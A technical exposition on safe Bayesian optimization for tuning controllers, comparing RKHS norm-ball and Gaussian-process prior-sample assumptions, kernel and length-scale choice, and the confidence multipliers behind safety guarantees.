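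So a machine that scores 1 at every gain is as safe as possible when h = 0, but with this kernel it violates the norm-ball assumption for every B. Adding a constant to the kernel fixes this because it adds the constant functions to the RKHS, as *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) explains. Replacing k with k + 1 raises the limit on |f(x)| from B to √2 B, but the limit on the slope stays at B/ℓ because the added constant cancels in the kernel distance. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) goes further and fits a polynomial trend alongside the kernel part.

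The more serious consequence concerns inputs far from the data. A Matérn RKHS contains bumps that vanish outside any small region the engineer cares to name, so a function in it can agree with all the readings and dip in a gap between them, at a price in norm. The squared-exponential RKHS contains no such bumps. Karvonen and Oates prove that n exact readings, placed anywhere in an interval of length b − a, bring the posterior variance over the whole interval below

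2 (√2 (b − a)/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!.

With the squared-exponential kernel on an interval one length scale long, ten readings crowded at one end push σ below 0.024 even at the other end. With a Matérn kernel, σ² at x cannot fall below a constant times δ^(2ν), where δ is the distance from x to the nearest reading. This difference is especially important for safe exploration, where trials have to be concentrated in the region already classified as safe. With the squared-exponential kernel, the uncertainty outside that region can shrink largely because of the assumption that f is analytic. Noise greatly slows this shrinkage, and Karvonen and Oates concede that the kernel is much less dangerous with noisy data, but they still recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as the default.

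### Saturation, contact and switching

Real controllers rarely produce analytic safety functions. Once a motor reaches its maximum torque, raising the gain further may have no effect, which makes f flat over that range of gains. A function in the squared-exponential RKHS that is flat on any interval is constant everywhere, and the only constant function in that RKHS is zero. The prior-sample assumption also rules out flat intervals, with probability one. A sample from a squared-exponential or Matérn prior takes equal values at two given inputs with probability zero, and a flat interval would require equal values at one of the countably many pairs of rational inputs.

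There may also be a corner where the flat part begins. A function of one input with a corner lies in the Sobolev spaces of every order below 3/2. A Matérn RKHS in one dimension has order ν + ½, so it can contain such a function only if ν < 1. Take a score that climbs in a straight line from 0 at a gain of −10 to 1 at a gain of −6, then stays at 1 up to −2. For the Matérn kernel with ν = ½ on an interval [a, b], the norm has an explicit formula:

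‖f‖ₖ² = ½(f(a)² + f(b)²) + (1/2ℓ) ∫ f² + (ℓ/2) ∫ f′².

With ℓ = 1 the three terms are 0.5, 2.67 and 0.125, so the norm is 1.81 and the function lies in the ball of radius B = 2. With ν = 3/2, the usual choice in safe controller tuning, the same function has infinite norm.

Adding gains makes this worse. If the score of a controller with d gains has a crease along a surface, the score still belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below 3/2, but the order of the RKHS is now ν + d/2. The engineer therefore needs ν < ½ with two gains, and with three or more, no Matérn kernel has an RKHS that contains the score.

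Contact and switching can make the safety function jump. The score may change abruptly when a robot's foot catches on a step instead of clearing it, or when a supervisor swaps controllers at some threshold. If the kernel is continuous, no function in its RKHS can jump, because the kernel distance between two inputs goes to zero as they approach each other.

Because f is the expected score, it averages over disturbances that move the point at which the foot catches, which turns the jump into a steep but smooth S-curve. For many rigs this probably puts f in a Matérn RKHS, but it does not make B small. If the switching point varies normally with standard deviation τ, a jump of height 1 becomes a curve with a steepest slope of 0.4/τ. With ν = 3/2 and τ equal to a twentieth of a length scale, the slope cap forces B to be at least 4.6. The squared-exponential RKHS excludes the S-curve however gentle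 it is, because the curve is analytic and levels off at two different values. Adding a constant to the kernel does not help, since it can bring only one of those levels to zero.

### The same function at different length scales

A value such as B = 2 has no definite meaning until the engineer states the kernel, including its length scale. In the formula above, increasing ℓ shrinks the term for the size of f and enlarges the term for its slope. The norm of the clipped score therefore falls from 5.2 at ℓ = 0.1 to about 1.3 near ℓ = 4.6, then rises again to 3.6 by ℓ = 100.

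With the squared-exponential kernel, changing the length scale ℓ can also put f outside the space. Karvonen and Oates give the squared norm as an integral over frequencies of the function's power divided by the kernel's spectral density. For the bump exp(−x²/2), which has width 1, the integral is 1/(ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)), which gives the following norms.

| Length scale ℓ of the kernel | RKHS norm of exp(−x²/2) |
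|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 |
| √2 ≈ 1.414 or more | infinite |

The bump's RKHS norm is well below B = 2 when the kernel lengthscale ℓ is 1.3 but infinite when ℓ is 1.5, and the engineer could not tell this from a plot of the bump.

Underestimating the length scale is safer than overestimating it, because the squared-exponential RKHS for a given length scale contains those for all longer ones. Reducing the length scale from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂ multiplies a function's norm by at most (ℓ₁/ℓ₂)^(d/2), and the engineer must raise B to match. With four gains (d = 4), halving the length scale can require a B four times as large, which makes the slope cap B/ℓ eight times as large and shrinks the certainly safe region accordingly. For a Matérn kernel with fixed ν, changing the length scale changes a function's norm but not whether the function belongs to the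 RKHS.

Software often re-estimates the length scale from the data during a run, which Fiedler and colleagues list among the complications. If an engineer keeps B fixed, each update changes the ball in which the safety function is assumed to lie.

### Does universality make the assumption mild?

The usual kernels are *universal*, meaning that on a closed and bounded set of inputs, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Fiedler and colleagues accept that this makes the norm-ball assumption rather mild as a qualitative statement about how rich the space is, but they call actual membership in the RKHS much more stringent. This longer account is better than their shorter one for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), which drops most of the qualification. The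 shorter paper calls membership harmless in most cases and criticizes only the need to know B.

Functions in an RKHS can approximate a function that the RKHS does not contain, just as fractions can approximate √2. Universality also cannot help an engineer choose a kernel because, as Karvonen and Oates observe, every kernel in common use is universal. The squared-exponential kernel and the Matérn kernel with ν = ½ are both universal, but only the Matérn kernel's RKHS contains the clipped score.

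If f is outside the RKHS, we can replace it with a nearby RKHS function g and raise the threshold h slightly to cover the difference. B must then bound the norm of g, and universality puts no limit on that norm. As the approximations get closer to f, their norms must grow without limit, at a rate that depends on why f is outside the RKHS.

The exclusion of constants from the RKHS has no practical importance, because a function with a small norm can approximate a constant closely. With ℓ = 1, the first six non-zero terms of the power series for the constant 1 give a function that stays within 0.00002 of 1 on [−1, 1] and has a norm of 1.65. Adding more terms increases the norm without bound, but very slowly.

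A close approximation to a corner has a large norm. Suppose g is in the squared-exponential RKHS and stays within ε of |x − ½| on [0, 1]. Comparing its values at five equally spaced inputs around the corner shows that its fourth derivative must reach at least 0.0066/ε³ somewhere. Since the fourth derivative is at most 10.2 ‖g‖ₖ/ℓ⁴, the norm of g is at least 0.00064 ℓ⁴/ε³. With ℓ = 1, that is more than 600 for an error of 0.01 and more than 600,000 for an error of 0.001. An engineer who wants the ball to contain even the coarser approximation must therefore enter a B above 600. This makes the algorithm useless, because from one exact reading of 1 with h = 0, the kernel-distance bound would certify no input more than 1/600 of a length scale away.

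### Where B would have to come from

An engineer must still supply B, the upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing this norm, such as weighted sums of coefficients, integrals over frequencies and limits of norms on finite sets of inputs, and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Calculations on a finite set of inputs give only lower bounds, and even those need exact values of f, which the engineer does not have. When safety is a hard requirement, the engineer cannot tune B by trial and error either, because the first errors would be the accidents the algorithm is meant to prevent. Nobody can say how large B must be to be safe, and a very large B may keep the algorithm from moving beyond its starting inputs.

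Lederer and colleagues also object to constants that are hard to calculate. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, also doubt that users can specify the norm of an unknown function. They drop this requirement and accept a controlled fraction of unsafe trials in exchange.

Engineers often know something about the height and slope of f, but these again give only lower limits on B. If f reaches a height M somewhere, then B must be at least M, and if it reaches a slope L, then with the squared-exponential kernel B must be at least Lℓ.

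For the Matérn kernel with ν = ½ and one input, the explicit formula for the RKHS norm depends only on the size and slope of f, so bounds on these give a bound on the norm. If |f| ≤ 1 and the slope is at most 0.25 in magnitude over the cart's range of gains, from −10 to −2, then with ℓ = 1 the squared norm is at most 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25, so B = 2.3 is valid. This makes it slightly too strong to conclude, as Fiedler and colleagues do, that nobody can at present derive a numerical upper bound from realistic assumptions in non-trivial cases.

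Even in this exceptional case, the approach certifies fewer gains than the slope limit alone. With that kernel and that B, an exact reading of 1 certifies gains within about 0.1 of x₀, while the slope limit used in the calculation certifies every gain within 4. Fiedler and colleagues propose using the slope limit directly, together with a limit on the noise, and leaving the RKHS norm out of the safety argument.

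## Safety guarantees proved for functions drawn from the prior

An engineer who assumes that the safety function f is a sample from the prior does not need a norm bound B, because the prior already assigns a probability to every event about f, including f lying below the threshold h at the next input. This makes the proof of safety short, but the resulting probability has an unusual meaning and depends on the prior being correct.

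### A band over a finite list of inputs

Suppose the engineer can choose the gain only from a finite list D, and the measurement noise is normal with known variance λ. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for a suitable multiplier β, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) contains f(x) for every x in D in every round.

1. Condition on all the readings taken before round t. At any fixed input x, f(x) then has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
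2. Bound the tail. If r ≥ c > 0, then r² ≥ c² + (r − c)², so beyond c the standard normal density is at most exp(−c²/2) times the same density shifted to start from its peak. A standard normal variable therefore exceeds c with probability at most ½ exp(−c²/2). Counting both sides, f(x) lies outside the interval with probability at most exp(−β²/2).
3. Add up the failures. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so in round t the band misses f somewhere in D with probability at most |D| exp(−β²/2), where |D| is the number of inputs. Allow round t a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these allowances add up to δ over infinitely many rounds.

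Setting the bound for round t equal to its allowance gives

βₜ = √(2 log(|D| π²t² / 6δ)).

With 1,000 inputs, δ = 0.05 and t = 10, the number inside the logarithm is about 3.3 million and the multiplier is 5.5. The loop makes no unsafe trial as long as the band contains the safety function, so with probability at least 95 per cent it never makes one.

The multiplier grows slowly, to 6.3 by round 100, or to 6.6 in round 10 with a million inputs, but it is still about twice what practitioners use. The tail bound accounts for a little of the excess, since the exact normal tail would give 5.1. The union bound is also loose, because it adds the failure probabilities at different inputs as if the failures never coincided. If the 1,000 gains lie evenly between −10 and −2 and the length scale is 1, a band that misses a smooth f at one gain will usually miss it at the neighbouring gains too.

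Srinivas and colleagues wanted the band for a different purpose, which was to bound *regret*, the total amount by which the inputs tried fall short of the best one. Their algorithm tries the input with the largest upper bound, so while the band holds, the shortfall in round t is at most the width of the interval there, 2βₜσ(xₜ). Their Theorem 1 adds these widths up. For a kernel with variance at most 1, the regret after T rounds is at most

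β_T √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + 1/λ))

for every T, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ_T is the largest *information gain* that T measurements can give, and the information gain is ½ log det(I + K/λ), which measures how much the readings reveal about f. In simulations on 1,000 inputs, with functions drawn from the assumed prior, the algorithm did better once they divided β² by 5, which cuts the multiplier by a factor of 2.2. A multiplier that is too small costs such an algorithm some reward. In safe exploration it can cost a machine.

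### Inputs chosen from the data

The algorithm picks each input after looking at the earlier readings, but the posterior is the same as if the engineer had written down the same inputs in advance. Once we condition on the readings before round t, the inputs x₁, …, xₜ are fixed, since the algorithm computes each of them from earlier readings. The selection rule depends on f only through those readings, so it cancels from Bayes' rule. In much of statistics, choosing inputs this way spoils the analysis, because the most promising of 1,000 noisy readings probably owes part of its promise to luck. Here the prior already accounts for that luck. For example, if the prior mean is 0 and the prior and noise variances are both 1, a single reading of 2 gives a posterior mean of 1, however the engineer chose the input.

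An accident can happen only at an input the algorithm tries, and it tries one per round. Given the data, xₜ is fixed and f(xₜ) is normal, so there is no need to sum failure probabilities over D. Srinivas and colleagues use the corresponding multiplier, √(2 log(π²t²/(6δ))), in a step towards their result for continuous domains. With δ = 0.05, it is 4.0 in round 10. The multiplier does not depend on the number of inputs, so D can be infinite, and the samples can be as rough as those of the Matérn kernel with ν = ½. Only the lower side of the interval matters for safety, so using the exact normal tail reduces the multiplier in the same round to 3.4.

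The result is better still for a run of fixed length. With β = 3, each trial is unsafe with probability at most 0.135 per cent, so the probability that any of 37 trials is unsafe is at most 5 per cent. With β = 2, the same limit allows only two trials. Many applications use β = 3 without a theorem to justify it, and this choice is defensible for a short tuning run if the prior is right.

The shortcut requires the algorithm to assess each trial using only the current interval at that input. Algorithms that keep the highest lower bound from any earlier round, or use the bounds at one input to infer that another is safe, need the whole band to hold. A controller that relies on its model at every state a robot passes through also needs this.

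### From a grid to every input

On a continuous range |D| is infinite, and the union bound gives nothing. Theorem 2 of Srinivas and colleagues applies the finite argument to a grid and then limits how much f can change between grid points. The domain must be closed, convex and contained in a d-dimensional cube with side r. The prior must also make steep samples rare: for some constants a and b, every coordinate j and every L > 0,

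P(max |∂f/∂xⱼ| > L) ≤ a exp(−L²/b²).

In round t the proof uses a grid so fine that, with high probability, f changes by at most 1/t² between any input and the nearest grid point. Such a grid needs on the order of t^(2d) points, but the multiplier depends only on the logarithm of that number:

βₜ² = 2 log(2π²t²/3δ) + 2d log(t²dbr √log(4da/δ)).

The error of 1/t² in round t is convenient for bounding regret because its sum over all rounds is finite, but it is too large at the start for safety. With a kernel of variance 1, the error in round 1 equals one prior standard deviation, so a safety proof would have to begin with a finer grid.

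Srinivas and colleagues note that the steepness condition holds for stationary kernels that are four times differentiable, which include the squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν > 2. The condition fails for the Matérn kernel with ν = ½, whose samples are jagged, and they conjecture that no theorem of this form holds there. The Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 is not four times differentiable, but it still satisfies the condition. Its samples have continuous partial derivatives, which are also Gaussian processes, and the maximum of a continuous Gaussian process over a closed and bounded region always has the kind of tail the condition requires.

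### A slope limit taken from the prior

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, turn the grid argument into a bound that a controller can compute. Cover the domain with M balls of radius τ. Let L_f and L_μ be limits on the slopes of f and of the posterior mean, and let ω(τ) be the most that σ can change over a distance τ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input x satisfies

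|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + (L_μ + L_f)τ + βω(τ), where β = √(2 log(M/δ)).

The term βσ(x) comes from the argument for finite sets, applied at the centres of the balls, and the rest of the bound accounts for the distance from x to the nearest centre. The bound applies to one data set, so a loop that collects new data in each round has to divide δ among the rounds.

The kernel and the data determine L_μ and ω, but not L_f, the limit on the slope of f. Engineers can sometimes get L_f from a rough physical model. Otherwise, they can derive it from the prior. The derivative of a prior sample along coordinate i is a sample from another Gaussian process, with kernel ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂xᵢ′. The number of small balls needed to cover the domain gives an upper bound on the expected maximum of that process, and the maximum exceeds its expectation by more than c with probability at most exp(−c²/2v), where v is the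 largest variance of the derivative. Combining the bounds for all coordinates gives a slope limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ_L, and the total risk becomes δ + δ_L.

This limit is very loose. For a single gain with a range of 8, a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and δ_L = 0.05, the formula limits the slope to about 100, but at least 95 per cent of such samples never get steeper than about 3. The second figure follows from the expected number of times the slope crosses a given level. In a synthetic test, Lederer and colleagues found that their constant was 10 to 100 times too large.

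The looseness hardly matters, because the radius τ is used only in the analysis and can be arbitrarily small. If L_f = 100, shrinking τ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ reduces the slope term L_f τ in the error bound from 1, which is one prior standard deviation, to a millionth, while the multiplier (at δ = 0.05) rises only from 4.4 to 6.9. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023) later also simplified the formula for ω(τ), so that it no longer depends on the data, in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*.

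The 2019 paper applies the bound to a robot arm with two joints and links of unit length and mass. The function f is an unknown part of the arm's dynamics, and the controller subtracts μ, the estimate of f, to make the joints follow sinusoidal paths. The state consists of two angles and two velocities, each between −π and π. The controller learns from 81 points with every component between −1 and 1, a region covering about 1 per cent of the state space. With a feedback gain of 7 and δ = 0.01, the bound implies that the tracking error stays within a computed region after an initial phase, and the joints converge to their paths. Lederer and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with 81 evenly spaced points between −1.5 and 1.5 and with gains of 15 and 3.

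Both tests are simulations, although the 2021 paper describes a "real-world robotic manipulator". They show that the bound can be computed and is small enough to be useful, even with a multiplier of about 13 for τ = 10⁻⁸. They do not test the 99 per cent guarantee, because they use only one arm, and its dynamics come from mechanics rather than from the prior. Lederer and colleagues also took L_f as known, so they did not use the constant derived from the prior.

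### Failures that repeat on the same machine

The probability in these theorems is taken over both the function and the noise, so the theorems bound only the failure rate averaged over the prior. They can hold even if every run fails for a set of functions with total prior probability δ.

Suppose measurements are exact, the kernel is squared-exponential with variance 1, the threshold is h = 0, the reading at the starting gain is 1, and β = 1.8. The algorithm may then try a gain about 0.52 length scales away, where 3.6 per cent of the prior samples that match the reading are below zero. If the machine's safety function is one of these and the algorithm tries that gain, it will cause the same accident every time the engineer restarts it, because the readings will be the same. With noisy measurements, the readings vary between runs, but the function still has the same dips between measured gains.

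Repeated runs on one machine can therefore fail together. If each of 20 runs failed independently with probability 5 per cent, the probability of at least one failure would be 64 per cent, and the probability that all 20 failed would be negligible. If the function alone determines whether a run fails, all 20 runs fail or none do, and both probabilities are 5 per cent. Shared failures make a long clean record more likely, but they invalidate any safety case that relies on repetition. An engineer who argues that harm requires three bad runs in a row, and calculates its probability as 0.05³, may underestimate it by a factor of 400.

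A smaller δ gives some protection for individual machines. By Markov's inequality, the functions on which more than a fraction q of runs go wrong have total prior probability at most δ/q. With δ = 0.05 and q = 0.05, that limit is 1, which rules nothing out. With δ = 0.0005, at most 1 per cent of functions can have a failure rate above 5 per cent. For 1,000 inputs in round 10, this smaller δ raises the multiplier only modestly, from 5.5 to 6.3. But the engineer still cannot tell whether a particular machine belongs to that 1 per cent, and the average over the prior does not determine how often the band contains one fixed function.

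### A population of machines or a degree of belief

One way to defend the prior is to treat it as the frequency distribution of functions across a population of similar tasks, as Srinivas and colleagues do in their tests on measured data. They took five days of temperatures from 46 sensors in a building, computed the covariance between the sensors from the first two-thirds of the data, and used it as the kernel. Each function to be optimised was the set of readings taken at one time in the last third. They did the same with a month of traffic speeds from 357 sensors on a Californian highway.

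In such a setting, the kernel summarises earlier functions from the same source, and δ is a long-run failure rate that anyone can check by counting failures on later functions. This check matters because functions can match the kernel's covariance without being normally distributed. A manufacturer with several hundred rigs from one production line could take this approach, but an engineer with a single prototype has no obvious population to use. The pendulum cart, for example, belongs to the group of all carts, all carts from this workshop, and all machines with four gains, and each group would give a different prior.

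The other defence treats the prior as a degree of belief about the single prototype, so 1 − δ is the engineer's confidence that no trial will be unsafe. Other people need not share that confidence. A technician standing next to the rig can reasonably ask how often this engineer's 95 per cent beliefs have turned out right, which is again a question about frequency.

Lederer and colleagues use an engineer's knowledge to constrain the prior. The engineer states plausible extremes for f and its slope, and the software then fits the length scale and amplitude to the data, considering only values for which the prior allows such extremes. In one of their simulations the function is (1 − tanh(100x₂))x₁, which is almost zero when x₂ is positive and almost 2x₁ when x₂ is negative. All 20 training points have positive x₂, so they don't show how the function behaves when x₂ is negative. Over 1,000 repetitions,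 the nominal 99 per cent bound was markedly more reliable with the constraints than with ordinary fitting. The improvement depends on the engineer's knowledge of the extremes, which the data did not contain.

Lederer and colleagues (2023) concede that a function with low prior density can lie outside a band that has high prior probability. They require the true function f to have high density and rely on kernel tuning to achieve this. Density seems the wrong requirement, because on a grid of 1,000 points a typical prior sample has about e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the density of the zero function, yet the band contains nearly all such samples. Instead, f needs to be typical, meaning about as high, as steep and as irregular as the samples usually are.

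### Priors that share no functions

Doubling a prior's amplitude moves all its probability to a different set of functions, and changing the length scale can do the same. This counts against the claim by Lederer and colleagues that the prior-sample assumption is weaker than the RKHS assumption and holds for any kernel settings.

Two Gaussian-process priors that differ only in lengthscale can give probability one to disjoint sets of functions. Suppose the prior has a Matérn kernel with ν = ½, variance 1 and lengthscale ℓ, and [0, 1] is divided into n equal steps. The expected squared change of a sample over one step is 2(1 − exp(−1/(nℓ))), which is close to 2/(nℓ) for large n. For almost every sample, the sum of the squared changes tends to 2/ℓ as n doubles repeatedly. This limit is 2 if ℓ = 1 and 1 if ℓ = 2, so the set of functions with limit 2 has probability one under the first prior and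 zero under the second. Two such priors are called *mutually singular*. By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, any two Gaussian priors are either mutually singular or *equivalent*, which means that they give probability zero to the same sets.

Whether two Matérn priors with the same ν are mutually singular depends on their behavior at high frequencies. For a prior with standard deviation s and length scale ℓ, the average power at a high frequency R is nearly proportional to (s²/ℓ^(2ν)) R^−(2ν+d). If s²/ℓ^(2ν) differs between two priors, the variances of infinitely many components of a sample differ by about the same factor, and the priors are mutually singular, as *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020) explains. Changing the length scale while keeping s fixed therefore always produces a prior that is mutually singular with the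 original.

When two priors have the same s²/ℓ^(2ν), a smaller mismatch remains, which shrinks like 1/R² relative to the power at frequency R. The priors are equivalent if the squares of this relative mismatch have a finite sum over all high frequencies, a condition that *Beyond Matérn* (2019) traces to Michael Stein's 1999 book on spatial interpolation, among other sources. The squares fall like R⁻⁴ and the number of components near R grows like R^(d−1), so the sum is finite only if d < 4. Hao Zhang proved equivalence for up to three inputs in 2004, and Ethan Anderes proved mutual singularity for more than four in 2010. Pillai (2026), in *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in ℝ⁴*, proved mutual singularity for exactly four, where the sum diverges, but only logarithmically. Tuning all four gains of the cart is a four-input problem, so adjusting the amplitude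 cannot make up for a wrong length scale.

The squared-exponential kernel is stricter still because its samples are analytic. With one input, the values on [0, 1] therefore determine the sample on the whole real line. The average of F(x)F(x + u) over x tends to the kernel's value at distance u as the averaging interval grows, so a single sample on [0, 1] determines its kernel exactly. Any two different squared-exponential priors are therefore mutually singular, and it is logically possible for a guarantee that holds for 95 per cent of the draws with ℓ = 1 to fail on every draw with ℓ = 2.

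The part of the claim by Lederer and colleagues that still holds is that a prior sample has a positive probability of coming close to any given continuous function. This is enough for some methods, such as the one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which draws so many samples that at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. The method relies on a lower bound on the probability that a single draw comes within ζ of a function with RKHS norm B. The bound is exp(−B²/2) times the probability that a draw stays within ζ of zero. For B = 5, the factor exp(−B²/2) is about one in 270,000. A positive probability is not enough for a 95 per cent band, because f must be among the draws for which the band holds.

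Lederer and colleagues also remark that some value of δ always makes the bound hold, though it may be very small. A δ chosen this way is no longer a failure probability. If the prior is badly chosen and β = 10 is needed to cover f on a grid of 801 points, the matching δ is about 10⁻¹⁹. That small value only corrects for the wrong prior and doesn't mean the bound is nearly certain to hold.

Mutual singularity does not by itself make a band fail, because it comes from infinitely fine detail that noisy readings never resolve. It is also symmetric, whereas the danger arises when the assumed length scale is too long. With a squared-exponential kernel, an assumed ℓ = 1 and β = 3, and again h = 0 and an exact reading of 1, the algorithm may move 0.32 away from the starting gain, where the engineer expects a 0.13 per cent chance that f is unsafe. The chance is actually 8.4 per cent if the function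 comes from the prior with ℓ = 0.5, and below one in a billion if it comes from the prior with ℓ = 2. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) describes the harmless case, in which too small a length scale leads to an under-confident posterior variance and so to wider intervals than necessary.

Equivalent priors can also lead to different safety decisions. With ν = 3/2 and up to three inputs, a prior with ℓ = 1 and standard deviation 1 is equivalent to one with ℓ = 2 and standard deviation 2.8. Even unlimited exact readings from one machine could not show which is right, and *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models* (2019) reports that with noisy readings, too, only s²/ℓ^(2ν) and the noise variance can be estimated consistently. This does not harm prediction in the long run, because the two priors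 predict equally efficiently once data fill the region, as *Unifying Compactly Supported and Matern Covariance Functions in Spatial Statistics* (2020) explains. But a safe-exploration algorithm has to decide which trials to permit before then. Far from the readings, the lower bounds with β = 3 are about −3 under the first prior and −8.5 under the second, so if the safety threshold lies between them, the algorithm would permit a trial there only under the first prior.

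## Safety guarantees proved for every function in an RKHS ball

Under the norm-ball assumption, the safety function f is fixed, so the only randomness is in the measurement noise. Exact measurements therefore give a bound on f that holds with certainty. With noise, the bound holds only with high probability and needs a larger multiplier, partly because the algorithm chooses its inputs after seeing earlier measurements.

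### Exact measurements

With exact readings, the posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of them, μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ), where w = K⁻¹k(x). The reproducing property turns f(x) and every reading into an inner product with f, so

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, r⟩, where r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖f‖ₖ ‖r‖ₖ in size. Expanding the second norm gives

‖r‖ₖ² = k(x, x) − 2wᵀk(x) + wᵀKw = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x),

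which is the posterior variance σ²(x). Every f in the ball therefore satisfies |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x).

No multiplier smaller than B would work for the whole ball. The function r is zero at every measured input and equals σ²(x) at x. Rescaled to norm B, it equals Bσ(x) at x and is still zero at every measured input. Its negative therefore has a dip of depth Bσ(x) at x. The posterior standard deviation at x is thus the depth of the deepest dip that a function of norm 1 can have there while being zero at every measured input. With the squared-exponential kernel, B = 2, and one measurement half a length scale away, a dip of 0.94 can go undetected.

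The same σ(x) is the spread of a prior sample around μ(x), given the readings. Kanagawa and colleagues trace the coincidence to a general identity. Let A be any continuous linear rule that turns a function into a number, such as its value at a point, its slope there or its integral. If F is a prior sample, then

√E[A(F)²] = max |A(f)| over all f with ‖f‖ₖ ≤ 1.

For a finite combination A(f) = Σᵢ cᵢ f(xᵢ), the standard deviation of A(F) for a prior sample F and the maximum of |A(f)| over the RKHS unit ball both equal √(Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)). The first equality holds because k is the covariance of F, and the second follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The error f(x) − μ(x) is one such combination. The slope cap for the squared-exponential kernel is another case of this identity. The slope of a prior sample has standard deviation 1/ℓ, so a function with RKHS norm at most B has slope at most B/ℓ.

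The identity applies to each input separately. At any single input, a prior sample differs from the posterior mean by more than 2σ(x) about 5 per cent of the time. Over a long range of inputs it will almost certainly do so somewhere, whereas a function of norm 2 never will. With exact readings, B alone is therefore a valid multiplier for all inputs and all rounds, with no union bound. This is true however the algorithm picked its inputs, because the inequality holds for any set of them.

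### What noise adds

With noise εᵢ in the readings, the weights become w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), and the error gains a second part:

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, r⟩ − Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ.

The earlier expansion now gives ‖r‖ₖ² = σ²(x) − λ Σᵢ wᵢ², so the posterior variance splits exactly into a share for interpolation and a share for noise. Suppose first that the noise is an opponent free to take any values. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to both parts together gives

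|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² + Σᵢ εᵢ²/λ).

Kanagawa and colleagues reach a closely related result by treating the function and the noise as a single function in a larger RKHS.

This inequality also holds no matter how the algorithm chose its inputs. But if the noise is normal with variance λ, each reading adds 1 on average to the sum, so the multiplier grows like √n. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and the same division of δ among rounds as in the proof for prior samples, the multiplier is 6.1 after ten readings and about 9.6 after forty. A better bound has to use the fact that random errors mostly cancel.

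The cancellation is easy to use if the engineer fixes every input before the first trial. The weights are then constants. Assume that the noise is *R-sub-Gaussian*, meaning that E[exp(uε)] ≤ exp(u²R²/2) for every number u, so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. Since Σᵢ wᵢ² ≤ σ²(x)/λ, at any given x there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ [B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(2/δ))] σ(x).

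In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) contrast this bound with the much wider one known for inputs chosen during the run. No term in this bound grows with the number of readings, and its multiplier is 4.7 when B = 2, R² = λ and δ = 0.05.

Safe exploration violates the condition because each new input depends on the noise in earlier measurements. Suppose f is 0 at some input and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The algorithm moves on if its first reading is +1, but if the reading is −1, it measures again and averages the two. Its estimate is +1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. On average, the estimate is 0.25 too high even though each reading is unbiased, and an overestimate can make an unsafe input look safe.

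The Bayesian proof avoided this problem by conditioning on the readings, which left f random with a known distribution. Here f is fixed, so conditioning on the readings would also fix the noise, since εᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ), and nothing random would remain.

### Multipliers for inputs chosen during the run

Theorem 3 of Srinivas and colleagues bounds the regret of their algorithm for functions in an RKHS ball. It assumes that the noise has mean zero given the past and never exceeds √λ in size. The band behind it has the multiplier

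βₜ = √(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)),

where γₜ is again the largest possible information gain. (In their notation, β is the square of this multiplier and B bounds the squared norm.) With B = 2, an information gain of 10, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 668. Take a kernel of variance 1 and λ = 0.01. Even if the multiplier stopped growing, the engineer would need about 4,500 readings at a single input to bring the lower bound there within 1 of the posterior mean. Srinivas and colleagues wanted the growth rate of the regret, for which a factor of 300 is harmless.

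In 2017 Chowdhury and Gopalan brought the multiplier down to

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

which is 7.3 in the same setting with R = 1. It also allows any R-sub-Gaussian noise. According to Fiedler and colleagues, analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms use this bound more than any other. It has an awkward condition, however: the λ in the software must be at least 1, whatever the actual noise. If the kernel has variance 1 and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first reading then cuts the posterior standard deviation at its own input only to 0.71. With λ = 0.01 it would fall to 0.10.

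Fiedler and colleagues recommend a third form, which they derive from the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

(The formula they display counts the log-determinant twice. The line of algebra beneath it has the form given here.)

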